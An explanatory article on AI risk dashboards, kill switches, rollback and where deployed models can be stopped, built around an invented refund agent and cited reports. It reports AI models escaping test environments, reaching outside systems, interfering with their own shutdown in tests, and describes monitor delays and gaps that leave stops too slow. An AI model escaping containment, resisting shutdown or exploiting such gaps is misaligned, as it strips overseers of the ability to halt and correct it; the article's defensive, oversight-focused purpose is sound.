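# Risk dashboards with kill switches and model rollback for deployed AI systems

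## What is an AI risk console, and what can its operator do?

An AI risk console, or risk dashboard, is a single interface that shows the state of running AI systems and lets an operator (an authorised person or the team on duty) stop or change them. The operator can halt a running job, take a model offline, or roll a system back to an earlier version that ran safely. A kill switch is any prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, in part or in full, so a console usually has several.

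The term "kill switch" is misleading for most AI systems because it suggests a single control. For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall put that question to several specialists in September 2026. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described a factory switch that shuts off every machine and said the AI equivalent was closer to an aspiration than a reality. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to talk about a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research institute, thought that shutting a system down at one site would be technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible.

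A risk console belongs at the easy end of Vermeer's scale. It serves an organisation that knows which systems it runs and has the authority to stop them. It offers little protection against a system that is no longer on the organisation's list. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them.

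### What a deployed model consists of

A deployed model is a trained model in real use. Its core is a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. The file does nothing by itself. Servers with specialised chips load it, take in a request and compute the reply, which engineers call inference. A busy service runs many identical copies on many servers, so switching off one machine rarely stops the service, because the remaining copies take over its traffic.

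Ordinary software surrounds the weights. It adds standing instructions to each request, such as a shop's returns policy, filters what goes in and out, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

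The difference matters to an operator because a fault can start in any layer. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty change that engineers released in July 2025 to the software that manages some of the company's servers. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT searches failed more often for about 35 minutes. The engineers fixed the problem by rolling back that code rather than the model.

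Many deployed systems are now agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software performs it with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal, change things in its surroundings, cope with new tasks, and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. The gap between two steps is a natural place to interrupt an agent, but stopping it does not reverse the steps already finished, which may have sent an email, deleted a file or moved money.

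### The four parts of a console

An invented example shows what the operator needs to see. An online shop runs a customer-service agent. The shop is the deployer, the party that uses a model in its own product or process. It rents the model from a provider, the company that makes or serves it. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy and pays the refund through a payment tool. It normally pays about 40 refunds an hour, averaging €30. At nine one Tuesday, the shop replaces version 14 of the agent with version 15, which has reworded instructions. The agent starts refunding the whole order when a customer returns only one item, and the average refund rises to €140.

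A console begins with a list of running systems, showing each one's version, owner, permitted tools and number of sessions in progress. Without the list, the shop's operator might not know that version 15 went live that morning, or that a second copy of the agent serves the Belgian website. The version entry has to cover more than the model's weights. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) collects reusable designs from 205 academic sources and 69 from outside academic publishing. It recommends a registry that tracks data, model, code and configuration together, so staff can trace a running component to exactly what went into it.

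The risk indicators are next to the list. They are measurements that tend to move when something is going wrong. The shop might watch refunds per hour, the average refund and the share of refunds above €100. All of these are indirect, because a recall of an expensive coat would also raise the average. A deployer cannot count on the agent's maker to supply them. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit, while 10 gave a detailed trace of the agent's actions. The shop could get around this by counting refunds in its own payment system.

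The console's controls halt, withdraw or replace a system, and they also differ between products. Of the agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented way, although they run on their own. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents together or withdraw the deployment, so the shop could not stop the refunds without also stopping the agent that answers questions about deliveries. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so an agent listed without a stop control may have one that is undocumented.

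The last part is the log, which must record what both the people and the machine did, and when. Lu and colleagues describe an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder, that stores a system's inputs, internal state and decisions, along with its operator's actions, and the time and place of each. In the shop, the accounts department can use the log to find every refund that version 15 issued, and a manager can see who stopped that version and why.

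*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) specifies the same four parts for a physics laboratory's control room.

### Halting, taking offline and rolling back

At 9:35 the average-refund indicator turns red. The operator opens one session and finds that the agent has so far paid five of a batch of twelve refunds for a late shipment.

To **halt** a running job or agent is to stop it at once, with the option of resuming it. The batch freezes after the fifth refund and keeps its place, while the model and every other session keep running. If the alarm was false, the operator can resume the batch and seven customers will have waited only a few minutes longer, so halting is the right response to a suspicion. In 2026, OpenAI built a control of this kind for a model that works on long tasks. A monitoring program reads the whole session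 as it develops, pauses it if the model seems to be getting round a restriction, and alerts the user, who can review the work and let it continue.

Even if the operator halts every open session, new customers can still start new ones. To prevent this, the operator can **take the model offline**, which means withdrawing it from service so that no user or program can call it. A shop that rents its model can do this only for its own use, by removing the agent from its website and cancelling the key its software uses to reach the provider. Only the provider can withdraw the model for everyone. Taking the agent offline makes sense when wrong refunds appear in session after session and nobody knows why.

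Complaints keep arriving while the model is off, so the shop needs a fallback to handle them, such as staff at a desk or a web form that pays claims under €20 by a fixed rule. Turning the model back on takes a deliberate decision, usually after some repair. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure during limited internal use of the company's long-task model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and added monitoring before restoring partial access.

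**Rollback** replaces the running version of a system with an earlier one, and customers may not notice the change. The operator can undo it by reinstalling the newer version once someone has fixed it. The target should be the last known safe model, which means the latest version that passed the operator's safety tests and ran without a serious incident, together with the settings it ran with. If the shop rolled back from version 15 to version 14, restoring the old weights alone would change nothing, because the two versions differ only in their instructions.

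Rollback works when a change to the agent caused the problem and the operator knows which change it was. It doesn't fix problems with other causes. If the shop's order database had started listing prices in cents where the agent expected euros, or if customers had shared wording that tricks the agent into paying, version 14 would have overpaid too.

| Action | What stops | What keeps running | How the operator undoes it | When it suits the refund agent |
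|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | One job, or every job open at that moment | The model, and any new session | Resume from the same place | One batch looks wrong and may be innocent |
| Take offline | All use of the agent by the shop's customers and software | The fallback, and the provider's service to others | Reopen, normally after a check | Many sessions overpay and the cause is unknown |
| Rollback | The faulty version | The service, on the earlier version | Install the newer version again | The overpayments began with version 15 |

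The operator would probably use all three controls on the same morning, first halting the suspicious batch, then taking the agent offline while someone reads the log, and finally restoring version 14 and bringing the agent back online.

None of this brings back the money. The loss depends on the time to stop, which runs from the first harmful action to the last and includes detection, decision and enforcement. Say the first wrong refund went out at 9:05. The indicator turned red at 9:35, the operator decided at 9:50 to take the agent offline, and the last wrong refund went out at 9:52. Detection took 30 minutes, the decision 15 and enforcement 2, for a total of 47. At 40 refunds an hour, the agent paid about 31 in that time, each about €110 too high, so the shop lost roughly €3,400. Halving the detection time would have saved about €1,100, while instant enforcement would have saved only about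 €150.

A shop that sees figures like these may want to let the console act by itself. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without a person, from showing data to acting alone. OpenAI's monitoring arrangement is somewhere in between, because software does the pausing and a person decides about resuming. How much to automate depends partly on process complexity and process stability. Process complexity is the number of interacting parts and possible states in whatever the console supervises. Process stability is how far normal behaviour stays the same over time, so that past data predict it. A refund desk is fairly simple, and its normal behaviour is fairly stable until the January sales change it.

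A console is software, so it can break too. A fail-closed design stops the model when the console fails, while a fail-open one lets the model keep running unsupervised. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system for tracking and stopping the company's research jobs, fails closed. Failing closed is an annoyance for a shop whose refunds stop during a console fault, but the choice is much harder for a system that routes ambulances.

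### Where the idea comes from

Chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades. These systems have their own sensors and valves, separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. When pressure or temperature passes a set limit, the system cuts the feed, opens vents and brings the plant to a state that engineers have already determined to be safe. AI operators can likewise keep the shutdown mechanism independent of the system it stops and define a safe state in advance. A safe state is easy to define for the refund agent, because pausing refunds for an hour does little harm.

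Automated trading programs send orders faster than a person can read them, so brokers and exchanges keep switches that cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones. The industry became more interested in these switches after August 2012, when faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $400 million in under an hour.

The feature switch, or feature flag, comes from ordinary software. It is a setting that a program reads while it runs, so staff can turn off one function without installing new code. If the shop put the payment tool behind such a switch, staff could stop the agent from paying while it went on answering questions. This is a more limited kill switch than taking the whole agent offline. Unleash, a company that sells feature flags, concedes that a simple flag would not have stopped an incident in which a model found an unknown security flaw and moved through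 a research network.

Lu and colleagues described an early version of the idea for AI in a catalogue first posted in 2022. Their "AI mode switcher" lets a user or operator turn the AI part of a product on and off, and they liken it to a kill switch. A built-in guard can keep the AI from running outside the conditions its designers intended, and a person can approve or override its decisions in critical situations. The switcher can also return the system to its state before a bad decision, which goes further than a version rollback, but it cannot recover money that has already reached a customer's bank account.

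The examples come from driving. Tesla drivers can switch individual assistance features on and off, and a staff member on Baidu's self-driving minibus can take over by braking. Both controls are inside a single vehicle and are used by someone sitting in it. The catalogue treats the version registry, continuous monitoring and the black box as separate designs. A risk console combines them with the switch on one screen, for an operator who may be watching hundreds of systems from another building.

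## Where can a deployed model be stopped?

Pressing a button on a console only sends an instruction. Other software or equipment has to carry it out, and the operator may not own it. When a customer of the online shop complains about a coat, the message goes from the shop's website to the agent's software, then across the internet to the provider's servers and onto chips in a data centre. The reply comes back the same way, and the agent calls the payment service to issue a refund. A cut anywhere along this path would stop the refund, but how much else would stop and who can make the cut depend on where it is made.

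*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer for policymakers from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines terms for describing where and how an AI system can be stopped. An intervention level is a place where someone can act to stop the system, from the hardware up to the software that lets an agent communicate. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control at that level, which may not be the company that developed or owns the AI system. The intervention action is what the owner does there, and it can be narrow or broad at every level. For example, a network owner can block one address or disconnect many, and a data-centre owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

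The path from the shop's customer to the data centre has seven such places.

| Layer | Who holds the control | What a stop there ends | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's access | The deployer for its customers, the provider for its account holders | That user's requests | Little, unless innocent people share the account or address |
| One tool or permission | The deployer, or whoever runs the tool | One kind of action, such as refunds | Legitimate uses of the same tool |
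| The application | The deployer | The agent, in that product | Everything useful the agent did there |
| The model endpoint | The provider; the deployer only for its own key | All calls to the model, or one customer's calls | Every product that relies on the model |
| The network | The company's network staff, a cloud company or an internet provider | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses | Other services at those addresses |
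| The chips | The cloud company or data-centre operator | Whatever runs on those chips | Other customers' work on the same machines |
| The data centre | Its operator | Everything in the building | Services that have nothing to do with AI |

### From one user to a whole data centre

Blocking a single user suits cases of misuse. If one customer found wording that tricks the refund agent into overpaying, the shop could close that customer's account and leave the agent running, although the customer might open a new account or pass the wording on. The provider may see only the shop's key, so if it can't tell shoppers apart, it may have to cut off the whole shop. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that the users of an application built on a model are harder to identify than the model's paying customers.

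The payment tool is a better place to stop the faulty version 15. Once the agent's permission to pay is withdrawn, the payment service rejects its payment requests even if it keeps sending them. Adding "stop paying refunds" to the agent's instructions would work only if the model followed them.

Withdrawing a permission works best when the agent has its own credentials. If it shares a password with the shop's accounting software, cancelling the password also cuts off that software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells an identity service that gives each agent a unique identity and grants access only for the length of a task, SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026. The "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, also targets the resources that agents need, according to Axios.

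Switching the agent off in the application stops everything it does on the shop's website, including its useful work, but may not stop what it does elsewhere. The second copy, on the Belgian website, would keep overpaying if its software read a different setting.

The model endpoint is the internet address that programs call to use a model. The shop can cancel only its own key, but if the provider's servers reject all calls, every product built on the model loses access at once. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could break customers' applications and send those customers to competitors, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns of possible disruption to daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for it.

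A network block cuts communication but leaves the programs at both ends running. If the agent had already started a script on one of the shop's servers, the script could keep running without the connection.

Hardware controls are even cruder. Disconnecting one chip may not stop the refund agent, since other copies of the model would take over, and it could interrupt other customers who share the chip. Some proposals would build the stop into the chip. In one that Nitzberg described to Hall, each data-centre chip stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Such a chip would fail closed, so a fault in the sending equipment would also stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible data-centre controls, including chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and measurements taken from outside a site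 that reveal what kind of work it is doing.

Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected that switches in chips would raise American chipmakers' costs and make computing more expensive worldwide. Castro also argued that buyers would worry that the US government could shut down their computers on its own authority. Castro was responding to two think-tank reports on export controls, and the objections apply much less to a data-centre operator that disconnects its own machines.

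Cutting the power to a building is technically simple for whoever runs it, as Vermeer's remark about unplugging a cable suggests. The shop can't do this because it doesn't control the building.

### Choosing the least disruptive stop

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest answering several questions before anyone orders a stop. Where is the incident coming from? Which intervention or combination of interventions would halt it with the least disruption? Who owns that intervention, and how can the operator contact them? How will someone verify that it worked?

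It is easy to see where to stop the refund agent. The fault began in the shop's own application when version 15 went live. The shop's payments manager could end the overpayments by withdrawing the agent's permission to pay, and the payment records would show within a few minutes whether refunds had stopped.

Stopping a deployed model gets harder as the source of the trouble moves away from the operator. When a malicious person uses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues think that several fairly contained actions could work, such as blocking the person's internet address, restricting access to the model or blocking the software that runs it as an agent. An agent that has escaped its test environment without the deployer noticing may require several broader stops, and the people who control them have to coordinate. It may also take a while to find out where the incident is coming from.

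TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes ways to stop an agent in some more ordinary failures. If an agent that approves requests has gradually acquired too many permissions, the operator can halt it, remove all its permissions and then restore only the necessary ones. If an agent is leaking data from a database, the operator can isolate it and block further queries. If a financial agent sends transactions to the wrong place, TechTarget suggests disabling it and blocking all its access to other programs until staff restore the last good configuration. This stop is broader than removing the shop agent's payment tool, and it makes sense if nobody yet knows what else the financial agent has affected.

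Choosing the least disruptive stop is risky because a narrow stop works only if the operator has diagnosed the fault correctly. If the operator blocks one customer but the fault is in version 15, the overpayments continue while everyone believes they have ended. O'Brien and colleagues' framework includes one invented case in which a company chooses a narrow stop and another in which a company rejects it. In the first, people build agents on a company's model after the company raises its hourly limit on requests, and some of the agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. In the second, attackers keep getting past a model's filters and extracting dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping access open for its approved customers, but decides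 that the attackers could break into those accounts, and removes the model completely.

When harm is spreading quickly and nobody knows the cause, a broad stop that is narrowed later is probably better than a narrow one at the start. The CSET questions don't settle when to do that. Feldgoise and colleagues offer them as a guide for policymakers and don't test them on a real incident, where finding the owner's contact details might take longer than the stop itself.

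### Graded responses, from proposal to product

In 2023, most applied work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with testing models before release. O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked what a developer could do if a dangerous model passed those tests, or became dangerous after release because users found new ways to extend it. They drew on incident response in cybersecurity and sorted the options into five groups.

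The first group of restrictions limits who can use the model, by blocking certain users or admitting only those on an approved list. The second caps the number of requests, users or applications. Restrictions on capability include filtering outputs, reducing how much text the model can consider at once, and preventing an agent from setting itself new sub-goals. Restrictions on use can forbid high-stakes applications or remove tools such as web browsing. The last group is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power and destroying the model's files. A developer may also have to withdraw older versions if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

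O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to combine these measures and trigger some automatically when a failure develops quickly. They also recognized that shutting down a model would get harder as customers came to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it.

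By 2026 many of the milder restrictions were ordinary commercial features. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the controls for deployed models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock had documented by May of that year. Ansari found that 15 of the taxonomy's 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing already had a commercial basis in production, including all seven enforcement mechanisms. These let vendors control who gets access, filter outputs, confine the service to certain regions, limit how fast requests arrive, restrict an agent's actions, isolate its tools, and suspend the service.

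Lowering a rate limit can slow a misbehaving agent without cutting it off. Anthropic, for example, allowed customers on its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier 4,000. For isolation, OpenAI supplied a ready-made environment for an agent's tools, while the other three vendors mostly left customers to build their own.

Deployed models have only a partial off-switch. Ansari defines the off-switch as documented procedures for slowing a customer's access, suspending it, retiring a model version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. Anthropic documents an escalation from throttling to suspension to termination. OpenAI promises notice by email before it retires a model, and Amazon and Google follow their usual procedures for ending a cloud service. Ansari reports no provider procedure for terminating a platform in a catastrophe.

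Most of these are also powers that a provider holds over its customers. A retirement notice doesn't help a shop that wants to stop its own agent within two minutes. The taxonomy's label "currently deployable" means that vendors sell the underlying feature, but it is little indication of how well the feature would work in an emergency. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

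### A kill switch on the deployer's side

A deployer can also buy a switch from a company other than the model's provider. On November 3, 2026, CrowdStrike added an "AI Kill Switch" to Falcon Guardian, its product for supervising agents. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the part customers could use at launch works through a gateway, software that passes an agent's requests to its models. Blocking an agent's access at the gateway leaves the model running for everyone else. CrowdStrike says the security team can do this at CrowdStrike's gateway or another company's, provided the agent connects through it.

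If that works as described, it would halt most agents, because an agent can't work out its next step without a model. The gateway can block only what someone has connected to it, so it would miss an agent that reached its model by another route. Finding those agents therefore matters, and according to CrowdStrike's product page, Falcon Guardian finds "shadow" agents as well as known ones.

According to CrowdStrike's press release, as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut it off from the corporate network. An authorised administrator triggers the action, and an audit trail records it. EconoTimes reports that CrowdStrike was still developing the wider controls and had given no date for terminating agents on endpoints (the laptops and servers where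 they run). CrowdStrike (2026) describes the launch more cautiously on its blog, as quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. In September, a CrowdStrike executive had told SiliconANGLE that the company did not yet have a kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect. The product is therefore very new, and these accounts come from the company that sells it.

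### Copies and connections that a console cannot reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and no console can stop those copies. Taking down the download page does not affect copies already on other people's machines. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because they considered the restrictions largely unenforceable there. Ansari likewise finds that shared monitoring cannot work for a model on a private computer with no network supervising it.

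Open weights may still be a reasonable choice for the shop. If it ran such a model on its own server, it would control the endpoint and the chips, and could unplug the server. It would have more control over its own copy than it has over a rented model, but none over a copy that a fraudster runs.

The fraudster could also retrain that copy. Ansari cites research showing that further training can disable a model's safety behaviour. A separate output filter, or the power to suspend an account, can still work after retraining if someone else runs the platform, but not on the fraudster's own machine. Governments pose the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate, and none adequate, against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. The off-switch is one of the 17, because the state doesn't need the platform where the switch is. Vermeer has explored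 "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system loose on unknown machines. Hall calls this idea far more speculative than cutting power or network access.

A shop that rents a model can disconnect from it but cannot switch it off, so another customer with the same problem will go on having it. Even the provider may need help to withdraw a model everywhere. Anthropic, for example, may need Amazon and Google to act, because customers can also reach its Claude models through their clouds. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers keep control of access to their models and take particular care where a partner has the weights.

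A 2026 incident shows how awkward divided control can be. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, which is promoting a kill-switch bill in the US Congress, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet. The models had entered the systems of three outside companies, using internet access that a third-party vendor should not have given them. Anthropic could have stopped its model, but closing the connection was presumably the vendor's job. The connection would have gone unmonitored if each had relied on the other to watch it.

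### Does a kill switch contain an incident?

Smith (2026) writes in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a more detailed case against kill switches after CrowdStrike's launch. In remarks that Slashdot reproduces, Kaushik compared a kill switch to an emergency brake and said it was no "rewind button". It may prevent further actions, but might not reverse earlier data access, system changes, messages or transactions. How well it works also depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which environments the switch covers, and whether an attacker has already compromised the agent or the security system.

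Kaushik is right about reversal at every layer, but operators can address the worry about coverage. An agent may have created a second set of credentials or started a program on another machine before anyone stopped it, and blocking its access to the model would leave both in place. Unleash gives an example of a misplaced control. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes feature flags, the year before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, but the failure was in a part of the system that feature flags don't control.

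The usual recommendation is to combine stops at several layers, as both O'Brien and colleagues and Feldgoise and colleagues suggest. If the refund agent had started copying customer records to an unknown address, the shop could have blocked its model access to prevent new decisions, cancelled its credentials so that leftover programs couldn't use them, and cut its server off from the network so that no more records left. Any one of these steps alone would have left a way for the incident to continue.

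Combining the three stops works well for systems the shop controls, provided that one stop can fail without disabling the others. If all three commands go through one administrator's account, an attacker who takes over that account can block them all. The combination also takes longer to arrange when the layers belong to different companies, and it cannot stop a copy of the model on a stranger's computer.

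Owners may also hesitate to stop a system. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts their competitive position. This is a practical reason to have narrow stops as well as broad ones, since an operator who can suspend refunds alone has less reason to wait than one who can only shut down the whole help desk.

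## How does a central stop work, and how fast is it?

In an emergency, an organisation running thousands of AI jobs at once has no time to find out who owns each one and how to switch it off. OpenAI faced a similar problem in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment. The company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that reached the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Engineers then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Many jobs involving the newest model were still paused on August 18.

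In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, its central system for tracking and stopping such jobs. The description of how it works and the speed figures come from OpenAI.

### How Control Room stops a job

Some of the jobs train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Others test a model, run agents or process data. All of them need output from a model, which they get by sending requests to an inference engine, the program that runs the model on the chips.

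凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, describes how a job is stopped. In an invented example, an agent practises repairing software in a job listed in Control Room as 4127. Whenever the agent needs its next step, the job requests model output, and the engine checks whether 4127 has permission to run. A monitoring model reads the agent's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, the monitoring software either alerts staff or pauses the job directly, depending on how serious the risk is. To stop the job, the software sends the identifier to Control Room, which marks 4127 as terminated. The engine then refuses the job's next request, so the agent cannot continue.

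OpenAI put the check in the engine, which is a better place than the job's own code because a job can't get model output without going through the engine. If each job had to look at a "stop" setting from time to time and shut itself down, the stop would work only for well-written jobs that were running normally. Researchers write many different jobs, and some would leave the check out or get it wrong. A job that hangs would never reach the check, and an agent with permission to edit the job's files might remove it. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation.

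The identifier has to be trustworthy for the same reason. If job 4127 could send requests under another job's number, Control Room would stop the wrong job and 4127 would keep running. Refusing output also does not stop ordinary programs the agent has already started, such as the shop agent's leftover script, so staff may still have to shut down the machine the job was using.

OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research job that uses model output. Its fail-closed rule covered fewer jobs in November. According to 凤凰网, it applied to all research jobs on frontier models, the company's most advanced, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

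Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models that customers rent. OpenAI says its public services are more centralised, and that it can already take a deployed model offline and respond to emergencies there. This is plausible, since a public service runs many copies of a few models behind a few entry points, while researchers start many kinds of jobs in many places. But OpenAI did not say how long a stop takes, so the refund agent's owner can't assume that a provider would withdraw a public model as fast as Control Room stops a research job.

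### Where the 35 seconds come from

OpenAI says a job stops producing output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. 凤凰网 reports that the 35 seconds begin slightly later, when Control Room receives the command. The two starting points are practically the same if software sends the command, but they could be minutes apart if a person has to log in and find the right job.

The delay occurs because the engines store recent answers from Control Room in a cache instead of checking with it on every request. If 2,000 jobs each requested output ten times a second, checking every request would take 20,000 queries a second. Keeping each permission for 30 seconds before renewing it would reduce that to about 67, so Control Room could run on far less equipment.

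However, a stored permission may be out of date. If Control Room terminates job 4127 one second after an engine renewed its permission, the engine will accept the job's requests for another 29 seconds. If the command comes one second before the renewal is due, the job stops almost at once. Commands arrive at random points in the cycle, so the average wait in this example is 15 seconds and the longest is 30. OpenAI's 35 seconds is also a maximum, and many stops should be quicker.

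OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants stops to take effect immediately. One way would be to keep permissions for only one second, which would require 30 times as many queries. Alternatively, Control Room could send a cancellation to every engine as soon as it terminates a job. Messages sometimes get lost, so permissions would still need an expiry time.

A shorter cache would also make the jobs more sensitive to small faults in Control Room. With 30-second permissions, a ten-second fault would interrupt only the third of jobs whose permissions expired during it, whereas with one-second permissions it would interrupt every job.

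### Adding up the time to stop

Enforcement is the last and usually the shortest part of the time it takes to stop a system. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

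A simple formula gives a rough idea of what such a delay costs:

harm ≈ rate of harmful actions × (detection time + decision time + enforcement time)

The September run lasted 165 minutes if the two and a half hours began with the alert, or 168 if they began with the acknowledgement. At an invented rate of two harmful actions a minute, the agent would have taken 334 in about 167 minutes. A 35-second stop following the acknowledgement would have ended the run at about 19 minutes, after 37 harmful actions.

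The table adds two more cases. The long wait in September counts as a slow decision because nobody gave an effective order to stop until the end of the wait. The 35 seconds for that order to work is an assumption.

| Case | Detection (minutes) | Decision (minutes) | Enforcement (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September timeline | 15 | 151.4 | 0.6 | 167 | 334 |
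| September timeline with instant enforcement | 15 | 151.4 | 0 | 166.4 | 333 |
| Stop ordered at the acknowledgement | 15 | 3 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 37 |
| Every step takes as long as OpenAI's August targets allow | 30 | 30 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 121 |

Instant enforcement would have prevented one of the 334 harmful actions, while a prompt decision would have prevented almost 300. Control Room is useful in this case mainly because it gives people and monitoring software a dependable command to send, and its speed matters much less until the earlier steps also take seconds.

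The August targets in the last row come from OpenAI's statement on pacing its research. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A stop could therefore take an hour even if everyone meets the targets. The Next Web (2026) reported on September 2 that the process still depended on people.

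If the teams are still unsure when the 30 minutes run out, they are supposed to pause the job, which is a sensible default. If they had to prove harm first, a job that might be harmful could run all night. The rule will also stop some harmless jobs, but in research that usually wastes only time and computing.

The acknowledgement in September shows that seeing an alert and stopping a job are separate events. Once one person has acknowledged an alert, colleagues may assume the problem is being handled, and that person may assume the automatic stop has worked. A console can guard against both mistakes by showing how much output a job has produced since the stop command and repeating the alarm if that amount keeps rising. It should also raise the alarm if someone acknowledges an alert but no stop command follows.

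The formula assumes that harmful actions come at a steady rate and that each does about the same damage. This is roughly true of the refund agent, but not of an agent that publishes a password in its first minute, because a stop in the second minute would be too late to keep it secret. The formula also underestimates harm when the rate of harmful actions grows. If the agent began at two harmful actions a minute but doubled its rate every 30 minutes, perhaps by starting more copies of itself, it would take about 46 harmful actions in 18.6 minutes and about 4,000 in 167. Roughly half of those 4,000 would come in the last half-hour, so even a late stop would be well worth making.

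### Stopping before the next action

The faster an agent works, the faster its stop needs to be. At two actions a minute, a 35-second stop lets one or two more actions through. An agent that makes five tool calls a second could make 175 in that time, enough to delete many customer records.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, include a deadline in their definition of losing control. A developer has lost control of the AI systems it uses inside its own company when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes these systems make within the time needed to prevent serious harm. A stop therefore has to be faster than the action it is meant to prevent, and even a stop button that works perfectly can be too slow.

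Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from safety engineering to an imagined AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with a diagram of who controls what. In this case, engineers and the agent both change the software, and a safety team oversees them. The analyst then works out how each command could lead to harm, including by coming at the wrong time.

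The paper describes a safety team that sends the command to kill a running copy of the agent after the agent has already produced dangerous output. The warning may have sat in a queue before it reached the team, or the team may have recognised the danger immediately and then lost time getting approval. No component has failed in either case, so an engineer who looked only for faults would not find the cause of the delay.

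The paper's review of public safety frameworks points to the same weakness, questioning whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is adequate given how fast agents act. It also finds that the published documents name nobody with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a system, although such a person may exist inside a company. In some arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI had described, monitoring software reviewed a coding agent's session only after it ended. By then, the agent's code might already be part of the company's software.

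OpenAI has since moved some of its monitoring earlier, which catches some problems while a job is still running. In the system it described in August, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These investigators and the people they alert still take time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the jobs it covered.

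Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that these delays occur at any particular company. The September timeline shows a real stop that came too late, whatever the reason for the delay.

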